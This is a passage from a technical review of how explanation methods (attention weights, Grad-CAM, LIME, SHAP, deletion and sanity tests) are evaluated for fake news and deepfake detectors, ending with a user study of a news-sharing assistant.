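Their case study is a false story about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An Iranian cleric had claimed that the Obama administration gave citizenship to 2,500 Iranians during the negotiations. The paper prints four comments with their weights:

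| Comment | Weight |
|---|---|
| The president "does not have the power to give citizenship" | 0.0160 |
| "Isn't graft and payoffs normally a offense even for a ex-president?" | 0.0086 |
| "Walkaway from their" | 0.0080 |
| "Wow! What's frightening is where will it end?" | 0.0051 |

The top comment is a sensible choice because it disputes the central claim. Shu and colleagues also count it as a success that the comment about graft ranks above the fragment "Walkaway from their", which they call unrelated. Their weights differ by 0.0006, and the fragment has more weight than the complete sentence below it.

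All four weights are small because the weights of all the story's comments add up to one. No comment has a weight above 0.0160, so the story must have had at least 63 comments. The four in the table account for less than 4% of the total weight. If the story had 217 comments, the average for PolitiFact, an equal share would be 0.0046, close to the weight of the last comment in the table.

Even the top comment can hardly have decided the verdict. Deleting a comment with weight $a$ divides its share among the others. If they keep their proportions, the average $\hat c$ moves by

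$$\frac{a}{1-a}(\hat c-c_j)$$

which for $a=0.0160$ is 1.6% of the distance between the comment and the average. Suppose the detector gives the story 0.90, and this comment's own score is five points of log-odds above the average, which would be a lot. Deleting it lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 2.12 and the probability from 0.90 to 0.89. Hundreds of comments together can still matter a great deal, but a list of five can't show that.

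The second-ranked comment is also a problem for someone looking for reasons to doubt the story, because its writer believes the story and is angry at Obama.

In a companion paper with the same short title, Cui, Shu and colleagues (2019) describe the public version of dEFEND, a website where a user enters a headline or the address of a tweet. The site displays a score for the story, along with the story's sentences and the top five comments, each with an "explainable score", which is its attention weight. The paper describes these sentences and comments as arguments that support the detection result, but the calculation allows a comment that counts against the result to rank first.

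### Stories without comments

The website can look for comments under a new story, but a story that has just gone online has none to rank, and Shu and colleagues kept only stories with at least three comments. *GCAN* (Lu and Li, 2020) avoids the need for comments by ranking the people who share a tweet, most of whom add no text. Its detector takes the words of the tweet and the profiles of the first 40 accounts that retweeted it, and co-attention gives a weight to each word and each account. It was 87.7% and 90.8% accurate on two Twitter collections, and about 90% accurate with only ten retweeters, though it still needs some retweeters. For a false tweet about a possible Ebola patient, the words with the most weight included "breaking" and "strict". In another example, the highlighted accounts tended to be new and unverified, with short self-descriptions. Lu and Li support these explanations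 only with case studies of a few tweets. The explanations also cover only part of the calculation, because the final layer combines five vectors and they use the weights behind two of them.

### "Attention is not Explanation"

dEFEND appeared in August 2019, in the middle of a dispute about whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had started it in February. If the weights were faithful, they argued, two things should hold: words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

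For the first, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the prediction changed when each word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. On film reviews, a recurrent network's attention had a $\tau$ of 0.37 with the gradients, which means about 69% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Its $\tau$ with the deletion ranking was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both values were close to zero. When the network processed each word separately before averaging, the $\tau$ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both collections.

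Low values don't prove that the attention ranking is the wrong one. Jain and Wallace concede that neither gradients nor single deletions fully explain a network. But the gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other much more than attention agreed with either.

For the second, they kept a trained network and changed only its attention weights. One film review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network put the largest weight on "waste". It scored the review at 0.01, which is very negative. They found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argue that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, showing a heat map of either one as the reason is misleading.

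For example, if two comments each have a score of 1.5 in the final layer, their weighted average is 1.5 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

### Deleting the top sentence

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks the vectors it averages by importance, leaving aside how these vectors relate to the original words. Their main models were hierarchical attention networks with two-way recurrent encoders, the design that dEFEND uses for articles. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recorded whether the predicted label changed.

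Some of the results favour attention. Removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, and in the exceptions the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But removing the top sentence changed the label in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. Many weight differences as large as 0.4 made almost no difference to the output.

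Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another, in order of either attention or gradient, until the label changed. In each of their models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder to mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. A two-way recurrent network seems to spread the evidence from a few words over the vectors of many others, so the weight on a word's vector is no longer a weight on that word. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) likewise found that attention follows the importance of these intermediate vectors more closely than the importance of the input words.

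Later tests on the words themselves gave similarly low numbers. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the word with the most attention and ran the model again. With the type of attention that dEFEND uses for words, this changed the label in 8.4% of cases on average. Ranking words by attention times gradient raised the figure to 11.7%. Adding a learned score for each word, independent of its context, raised attention times gradient to 14.0% but lowered plain attention to between 6.5% and 7.3% in the two versions with reported figures.

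Redundant evidence may explain why so few labels changed, but not why gradients did better, since both rankings faced the same redundancy.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but criticized the second experiment. A network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so replacing the weights by hand produces a combination that training never produced. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text. A review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one score, so many different sets of weights can give nearly the same score. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

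Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed better tests. The simplest is to fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain the model. On two collections of news texts, this lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped both collections from their later experiments.

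Another test gives the weights of a trained recurrent network to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they wouldn't help. These are the F1 scores for two medical tasks and two collections of film criticism:

| Weights for the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
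| Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights beat the simpler network's own on every task, so they do contain information about which words matter. The adversary is a second recurrent network, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions as the first but with different attention. Its loss for each text is

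$$\mathcal{L}=\text{difference in predictions}-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_{\text{adversary}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{original}})$$

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Except on anaemia, the adversary's weights were poor guides.

The adversary did, however, make nearly the same predictions as the original network with different attention weights. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its predictions differed by 0.014 on average. The distance between their attention weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the only faithful explanation of a prediction, but that attention can still give a plausible explanation.

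Their results also weaken the argument from alternatives. The adversary is a different network from the original, so each network's weights could be faithful to its own calculation. Removing what a detector's weights highlight, as Serrano and Smith did, is a more direct test of whether the weights describe that detector. On that evidence, attention is a rough guide to importance, better than chance but usually worse than gradients.

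### Weights without a sign

All of these tests measure how much an input matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, also considered whether the input supports or opposes the prediction. Attention weights have no sign, but people generally read a large weight as support for the prediction.

Their test takes the input $x^*$ with the largest weight, removes it, and measures the change in the probability $f$ of the predicted label:

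$$\Delta C=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }x^*)$$

If the weight is positive and $\Delta C$ is negative, removing the supposed reason has made the model more confident, so the explanation counts as a violation. The toy detector fails this test on the nurse's comment. Without that comment, "Share this with everyone" gets all the comment attention, the sentence weights shift to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score for "fake" rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

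Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets, averaging over three ways of removing an input. These are the shares of violations:

| Explanation | Recurrent, convolutional and other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weights | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the input with the most attention worked against the model's answer almost as often as one chosen by random scores. This result comes from two models that answer questions about images, so the figure could differ for a text classifier. Attention still helped identify inputs that mattered, since removing the most attended ones lowered the model's confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random ones.

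The left-hand column is closer to dEFEND because it includes recurrent text classifiers. In that column, attention did better than random scores but was still wrong about 30% of the time. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, removed most of the violations.

The lack of a sign on attention weights is a serious problem for fake news detection, because commenters take sides. Shu and colleagues define a comment's explainability by how strongly it expresses a belief that the news is fake *or* real, so by design a highly ranked comment may express either belief. Word weights are ambiguous too. In XFake's ATTN, a dark shade on "Russia" may mean that the word lowered the score.

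### Which objections apply to dEFEND?

dEFEND's attention weights can't show whether a comment counts for or against the verdict, because softmax makes every weight positive. No experiment could remove this limitation. It is still unknown how often dEFEND's top comment counts against the verdict. Liu and colleagues' figure of 0.309 is an average over other tasks, and the rate for comments under news stories could be higher or lower.

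The mixing of information also affects dEFEND's explanations, but only the sentence weights. The sentence vectors come from a two-way recurrent network, so a large weight on one sentence may reflect evidence from the sentence before it. (The comparison with ClaimBuster would have hidden this, because it counted neighbouring sentences as matches.) dEFEND encodes each comment separately, so a weight on a comment's vector is a weight on that comment, although its size also depends on the article.

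It is less clear whether other weights would give the same verdicts. With 217 comments and two labels, the weights can vary even more freely than in the film reviews, so alternatives should be easy to find. But Jain and Wallace left out models in which two texts attend to each other, as they do in dEFEND, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used ordinary attention over one text. Shu and colleagues trained dEFEND on five splits but don't report whether the same comments ranked highest each time. If two training runs gave the Iran story the same score but different top comments, users should know that before they treat a lead of 0.0006 as meaningful.

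Shu and colleagues also don't report a version of dEFEND with equal attention weights. If such a version were also about 90% accurate on PolitiFact, the ranking would have little to do with dEFEND's success. Their version with separate attention for sentences and comments still learns its weights, so it can't show whether dEFEND would do as well without learning them.

The sign of each comment's contribution would be easy to add. In dEFEND, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to a comment's weight is the score of its vector in the final layer, so attention times gradient is the last column of the toy table. The display could then list the comments that raised the score separately from those that lowered it. Programmers would need to check the labels first, because the paper codes "fake" as 0 in one section and as 1 in another. Adding the sign still wouldn't make one comment among 217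 decisive. Deleting a comment that counts weakly towards "fake" could also raise the score, because such a comment can lower the average if the others count more strongly.

### From raw weights to combinations

Later work has not concluded that raw attention is a valid explanation in general. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) rejects it based on human studies, which can't settle whether the weights are faithful. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 had argued mainly from experiments, and cites work suggesting that the answer depends heavily on the task. That is a reason to run the tests on fake news detectors instead of relying on results from film reviews.

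By 2025, researchers were often using raw attention weights as a baseline or as one part of a larger method. *PLEX* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on BERT in which gradient-based methods gave consistent results and attention was less reliable. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares a method based on a network's internal activations with raw attention and with "rollout", which combines the weights of successive layers, on models ranging from BERT to Llama-2. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) builds attention into Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, and tests the result on film reviews and news topics.

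Such combinations need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with agents that run on companies' closed models. dEFEND is small enough to run on one's own machine, where a single backward pass can compute the gradients for all the comments on a story.

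## Heat maps on images

A backward pass can also show which parts of a photograph affected a detector's score. A photograph has no ready-made units like words or comments, so most methods colour the cells of a grid or small groups of pixels. How well anyone can check the resulting saliency map depends on whether someone altered part of the photograph or gave a genuine photograph a false caption.

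### Grad-CAM on four cells

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that many later studies of manipulated pictures use. It works on convolutional networks, which slide their windows over a picture instead of a text. The network produces a *feature map* for each pattern it has learned, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to be meaningful and still have a position in the picture.

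Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ its number of cells, and $y^c$ the detector's score for class $c$ (here "fake") before its conversion to a probability. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient over its cells:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

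$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\right)$$

A hypothetical detector of manipulated faces has two feature maps, each two cells by two. One responds to blurred edges and the other to natural skin texture.

| Cell | Blur (gradient) | Texture (gradient) | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM | Fall in score if covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1 (0.2) | 3 (−0.2) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| top right | 4 (0.1) | 1 (−0.2) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
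| bottom left | 0 (0.5) | 2 (−0.2) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| bottom right | 3 (0.8) | 0 (−0.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The average gradients are 0.4 for blur and −0.2 for texture, so the top right cell gets 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. ReLU removes the two cells on the left, where natural skin counts against "fake". Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the features that support the class, because negative cells in an ordinary photograph probably belong to another object. In a two-class detector, the removed cells are the evidence for "real", and a user would have to request a second map to see them.

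The last column shows what would happen if covering a cell set both of its features to zero and the gradients stayed the same. Grad-CAM makes the top right cell the brightest because it has the most blur. The score barely depends on blur there, but averaging the gradients hides this. The problem doesn't arise in networks that average each feature map before a final weighted sum, because all the gradients of a map are then equal.

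Real maps are coarse too. In two well-known networks, the last layer has 14 × 14 cells, each about 16 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 pixel picture. Software smooths the grid before laying it over the photograph, so the map looks more precise than it is.

### Covering one patch at a time

The last column can also be filled in by covering one patch of the picture at a time, running the detector again, and recording how far the score falls. This is perturbation applied to pixels. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's map looked very similar to the one from covering patches. Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and part of a backward pass, while covering 196 patches takes 197 runs.

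As with deleted words, the detector may react to the change itself. This is a particular problem with manipulated faces, because a black square on a cheek is itself a manipulation. Gowrisankar and Thing tried blacking out regions, filling them with a random value and blurring them, and found that these changes could even raise a detector's accuracy on fakes. Researchers have therefore looked for less conspicuous ways to alter a face.

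### Five methods and one face detector

Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, compared five explanation methods on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 original videos and 4,000 manipulated ones. Two of its four types of manipulation replace the face (DeepFakes and FaceSwap), and two change the expression (Face2Face and NeuralTextures). The team took ten frames from each of 127 test videos for each type of manipulation, giving four sets of 1,270 images. The detector was the convolutional network EfficientNetV2.

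Besides LIME and SHAP, the team tested three methods made for images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. RISE masks random parts of the picture thousands of times, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score the masked picture receives. SOBOL divides the picture into a grid, blurs the cells by varying amounts and calculates how much of the variation in the score each cell accounts for.

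To test a map, the team divided the face into about 50 segments of similar pixels and picked the three with the highest average value in the map. A program then added faint noise to those segments only, adjusting it up to 50 times, until the detector labelled the image "real". If a map has found the regions that matter, the noise should fool the detector often, so low accuracy is good:

| Accuracy after noise in the top three segments | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
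|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no noise) | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 24.5% | 48.4% | 55.9% | 19.7% |
| SHAP | 45.0% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 34.4% |
| SOBOL | 49.0% | 51.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 57.1% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 43.2% |
| RISE | 68.6% | 62.2% | 73.4% | 51.3% |

LIME comes first on three types and close to first on FaceSwap. Frames from the same video look alike, so the sample is probably closer to 127 than to 1,270, and a figure near 50% then has a standard error of about four points. The differences on FaceSwap among the top three methods mean little, but LIME's lead of 20 points on DeepFakes is too large to be chance. The team also measured how far the score fell. On DeepFakes the average fall was 0.54 with LIME's segments and 0.22 with RISE's. (They call this measure sufficiency, but it is closer to comprehensiveness, and a large fall is good.)

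Two choices in the set-up may have affected the ranking. LIME directly scored the same segments that the team later attacked in the test, whereas the team had to average the other maps over segments that didn't match their grids. For Grad-CAM++, the team also averaged over all convolutional layers, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM separates classes much less well in earlier layers. A Grad-CAM++ map from the last layer alone might have done better.

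Tsigos and colleagues also ran the rival test of Gowrisankar and Thing on 150 images per type. They used each method to explain why the detector labelled the *original* image "real", then added noise to the regions it identified, but in the fake. SOBOL did best on three types and SHAP on the fourth. On the same DeepFakes images, LIME ranked first in the team's own test, where the detector's accuracy fell to 10.1%, but last in this one, where it was 36.7% after the noise. The team argues that users want an explanation when the detector reports a fake, which is a good reason to prefer their test.

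A year later, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, changed how the explanation methods cover a region. They first add noise, too faint for a person to notice, to the whole fake until the detector labels it "real". LIME and the others then replace a region with the matching piece of this image instead of grey or blurred pixels. With this change to LIME, accuracy after the attack was on average 10.5 points lower than with the original version, and on NeuralTextures it was 5.6% instead of 19.7%. RISE got worse on two of the four types. Explaining one image with LIME took 20.8 seconds instead of 4.4.

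The new patches surely disturb a face less than grey ones do. But the explanation now favours regions where faint noise can fool the detector, and the test gives high scores for choosing those regions. The team points out that one kind of noise covers the whole image and the other only a few segments, so the two steps don't overlap. But both steps use the same technique, and a different kind of test would be more convincing.

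### Checking a map against the altered region

Whoever manipulates an image can record which pixels changed, and researchers can compare this mask with the saliency map. Fake articles rarely allow such a check. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that in 82% of correctly classified fakes, Grad-CAM or a second map of forensic traces overlapped meaningfully with the altered region. This figure counts a fake as a success if either map overlaps, and overlap is easy to achieve when the mask covers a whole swapped face.

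Smaller edits make the check harder to pass. *RLDF* (2026) describes fakes in which only one part of the face has changed. Its detector learns a mask as part of its calculation. When only the eyes were fake, the mask concentrated on the eyes for all eight face-swapping methods. On whole-face fakes from other collections, it centred on the eyes, nose and mouth.

Overlap shows whether a map points to the right place, not whether it is faithful. A detector could recognise a swapped face by compression traces in the background. A faithful map would then highlight the background and fail the overlap check, while an unfaithful map that always marks the middle of the face would pass. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps from two networks for the same image, one spread over the upper face and the other focused near the eyes. Both could be faithful because they describe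 different networks. The paper warns against treating such a map as a verified marker of manipulation.

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, directly tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heat maps by dividing each image into 64 patches and removing them one at a time. The patches were ranked by how much their removal changed the "fake" score and by their Grad-CAM values, and faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the two rankings. Across 20 programs for making fakes, faithfulness rose with the detector's ability to tell each program's fakes from real images (r = 0.94). Where the detector was nearly guessing, Grad-CAM's ranking was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing patches.

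The relationship may partly reflect noise, because if a detector hardly responds to any patch, there is little for the map to predict. Either way, the maps are least useful for fakes from new programs, which detectors recognise worst. Biswas first tried an ordinary deletion test, which produced the opposite ranking because the good detectors' scores were too close to 1 to change much. The Portuguese news detectors had the same problem.

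Even a faithful heat map that highlights the right region may not help a person who can't see anything wrong there. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), in *Counter-DECEIVR*, note that detectors increasingly rely on fine traces that people can't perceive, some of them spread over the whole image. They propose showing a second picture instead, a slightly edited version that the detector labels "real". An image generator turns the fake into noise and back, while the detector's gradients steer the result towards "real". The user can then compare the two pictures to see what changed. But the method uses a Grad-CAM map to decide where to edit, so the edits aren't independent evidence that the map was right.

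Other researchers put the explanation into words. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes XPlainVerse, a collection of a million real and manipulated images with written explanations. The team turns the explanations into rough masks for training its detector. The masks mark where the wording and the picture seem to agree, not which pixels someone altered.

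### A genuine photograph with a false caption

Much visual misinformation involves no altered pixels. Someone takes a real photograph of one event and presents it as another. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, built a large collection of such mismatches from photographs and captions published by The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. A program kept each caption and looked for a misleading photograph in one of four ways:

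- a photograph that resembles the caption's content
- a photograph whose own caption has a similar meaning
- the same person in a different context
- the same type of scene at a different event

For example, it matched a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 earthquake with a photograph of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. Each caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a detector can't succeed by using the text alone. The full collection has about 988,000 pairs. A smaller version with equal numbers of the four types has 71,072 pairs for training, 7,024 for validation and 7,264 for testing.

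The main detector uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million picture-text pairs from the web to give matching pictures and texts similar representations. Luo and colleagues trained it further to label picture-text pairs as genuine or falsified.

| | All pairs | Genuine | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on the balanced version | 60.2% | 70.1% | 50.4% |
| CLIP, trained on all four types in full | 66.1% | 75.7% | 56.5% |
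| CLIP, photograph only | 52.9% | | |
| People, on 200 of the pairs | 65.6% | 96.2% | 35.0% |

On the same 200 pairs, the second detector in the table scored 66.5%, about the same as the people, who weren't allowed to use a search engine. The people accepted nearly every genuine pair but also most of the false ones.

For some of these pairs, Luo and colleagues drew heat maps with a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines attention weights with gradients. One caption reports that David Cameron and his entourage have returned to the European Council headquarters. After the additional training, the map covered the entourage as well as Cameron. In another pair, about the airline Tigerair Australia, the detector seems to have detected the name "Germanwings" in the photograph. The team treats these selected examples as a qualitative analysis, not as a test of the maps.

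In their failure case, the caption mentions marches, but the photograph shows two people in the foreground and no crowd. The detector labelled the image and caption incorrectly, and the heat map highlighted the two people. A person would have been suspicious because the crowd was missing, but a heat map cannot highlight something that isn't in the image. A mismatch like this isn't always a sign of deception, since genuine captions often mention people who aren't in the picture.

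More generally, a photograph like this has no false region, because the error lies in the relation between the picture and the words. A researcher therefore has no mask to compare with the heat map. The same photograph can match one caption but not another. In the part of NewsCLIPpings that matches people, Luo and colleagues balanced the photographs so that a detector without access to the captions can only guess.

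Suppose a detector gives the airline pair a score of 0.90 for "falsified", and 0.30 if someone covers the name on the plane, deletes "Tigerair" from the caption, or does both. The heat map assigns 0.60 to the name on the plane, and highlighting over the caption assigns 0.60 to "Tigerair". Neither display shows that the two conflict. The calculation for pairs of words used earlier does capture it:

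$$I=0.90-0.30-0.30+0.30=0.60$$

The effect comes entirely from the combination of the name on the plane and the word "Tigerair". A line connecting the two would explain this better than two bright spots, especially since a correct caption could also produce a bright spot on the plane.

Some detectors now measure how well an image and its text match. *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) describes one that measures the inconsistency of both individual image patches and the whole image with both single words and the whole text. These relations suit miscaptioned photographs better than image regions do, though anyone who displayed the model's learned weights as an explanation would still have to test them. *Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2025) describes a model that learns to draw a box around the forged part of an image. That works for a swapped face, but in a miscaptioned photograph no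 part of the image is forged, so the model has no correct box to learn from.

The best evidence is often outside the image-caption pair. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) explains that later researchers searched for each image in NewsCLIPpings and added the captions they found to the dataset. A reader would learn far more from an earlier caption that places the photograph in Chile than from any colouring of the highway.

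### Resetting the network

A map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the detector. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraws the map after each step. The second trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. Both networks are useless on new pictures, so a map that explains what the original network learned should change.

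Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from both failed methods barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

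After the team randomised many layers, the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Someone judging only by eye could have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified during backpropagation did respond to random weights.

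These checks are easy to apply to news images because they don't require knowing which region is false. They are especially important for faces, because the eyes and mouth have strong edges and are also where a face swap is likely to leave traces. An edge detector would therefore produce a plausible explanation of a fake. Before trusting a map that highlights the eyes and mouth, a developer should reset the network's weights and see whether the map still highlights them. If the map changes, it depends on the network's weights, but it may still rank the regions incorrectly.

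For miscaptioned photographs, a developer could add a third check by keeping the photograph and swapping the caption. The name on the plane may stay equally bright on the heat map, because the detector might rely on it in both cases. But if the map separates positive from negative contributions, the name should count towards "falsified" with the Tigerair caption and towards "genuine" with a Germanwings caption.

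### Black patches on breast scans

Deletion tests can also rank the methods, but the result depends on how the test removes a patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using 116 breast MRI scans and a transformer that labels each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in order of importance, 5% at a time, and averaged the model's confidence over the steps; a lower average is better. To remove a patch, they either filled it with black, white or the scan's darkest value, or used *attention masking*, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation.

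| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, even the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines attention weights and gradients across layers), hardly beat a random order, probably because the model reacted to the black itself. With attention masking, both were far ahead of random. Which of the two was better depended on the test. Gradient Attention Rollout was better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM was better when the team started from an empty scan and restored the most important patches first. These differences are within the margins of error, so the two are best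 treated as equal, and the failure of the black patches is a more important result than their ranking.

HiResCAM multiplies each feature by its own gradient, which avoids the averaging that misplaced the brightest cell in the toy example. It still did worse than Grad-CAM under every kind of removal, so a more exact formula doesn't guarantee a better map.

This ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a method for news photographs, because the model was only 57% accurate and scans differ greatly from press photographs. The sensitivity to black patches is more likely to transfer, since Gowrisankar and Thing found something similar with faces. Attention masking could also be applied to the CLIP detector of Luo and colleagues, because the version they used for their heat maps is a transformer. EfficientNet has no attention between patches to mask, so the realistic patches of Tsigos and colleagues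 are a more suitable substitute for such detectors.

Tests with people can also reverse a ranking. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods on photographs of animals, with 20 to 25 responses per survey. When participants had to pick the map for the correct animal out of four, Grad-CAM came first with 43.9%, and FullGrad got 23.7%, slightly below chance. When they rated whether the maps for one species of bird highlighted similar parts each time, FullGrad came first and Grad-CAM last. Consistency may not be a good measure here, because an edge detector would probably score well on it too.

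## What readers do with the explanations

Deciding whether to share a news story is harder than picking out the map for the right animal. Mohseni and colleagues studied this decision with the headline assistant whose four detectors include the 60-tree mimic model. They recruited 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked each to find 12 true stories to share with social media users. Participants could also skip a story or report it as fake. The team excluded 19 people who spent less than ten minutes on the task or hardly used the interface, which left 201.

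Each participant used one of five versions of the assistant:

| Version | What it displayed | Where the explanation came from |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | headline and related articles | (no assistant) |
| Prediction only | also a prediction and its confidence | (no explanation) |
| Heat maps | also shading over the words of headlines and articles | two recurrent networks with attention |
| Attributions | also a bar for each article, its top three sentences, and a ring chart for headline, article and source | hierarchical attention network (bars and sentences), mimic model (ring chart) |
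| All explanations | everything above | all four detectors |

The heat-map and attribution versions both use attention weights, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test attention against mimic learning. In the attribution version, the bars and sentences come from attention weights, and only the ring chart comes from the mimic model. The versions also describe different things, since the heat map shades single words and the attribution version rates whole articles and sources. If one group does better, the experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible.

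Mohseni and colleagues kept the assistant's accuracy at 75% for every participant. Half of the stories were true, and the assistant made one wrong prediction after every three right ones, with as many false alarms as missed fakes. Participants didn't know about this pattern, and nobody told them afterwards whether a story had been true.

### Nine true stories out of twelve

With all the explanations, 75.05% of the stories that people shared were true, compared with 68.4% without an assistant. That is about nine true stories out of twelve instead of eight, and the difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.050). People with all the explanations also did significantly better than the baseline group at reporting fake stories. (The individual scores contain an oddity. They range from 46% to 92%, but nobody who shares exactly 12 stories can score 46%, so the team may have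 counted some extra ones.)

The group that saw only the prediction came in between, and adding explanations made no significant difference. With about 37 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is roughly 2.5 percentage points, so a gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

Someone who shared every story the assistant labels "true", without reading the explanations, would also share 75% true stories. Four of the eight stories are true, and the assistant labels three of these and one fake as "true". People with all the explanations didn't follow the assistant that closely, but on average they did no better than if they had.

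### Guessing the assistant's answer

During the last four stories, a pop-up question asked participants to guess the assistant's prediction before they saw it. Those shown all the explanations guessed correctly 62.20% of the time, significantly more often than those shown heat maps (54.65%). But no group shown explanations did significantly better than the group shown only the prediction, and the heat-map group did slightly worse. With about 40 people answering four questions each, the heat-map group's score has a standard error of about four points, so it may be no better than chance (50%).

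Even 62.20% may not reflect much understanding. Suppose a participant knows nothing about the assistant and just answers with their own opinion of the story. If the participant is right with probability $h$, the assistant is right with probability $m$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the two give the same answer with probability

$$hm+(1-h)(1-m)$$

With $m=0.75$ and $h=0.684$, the baseline group's score for shared stories, this is 59%.

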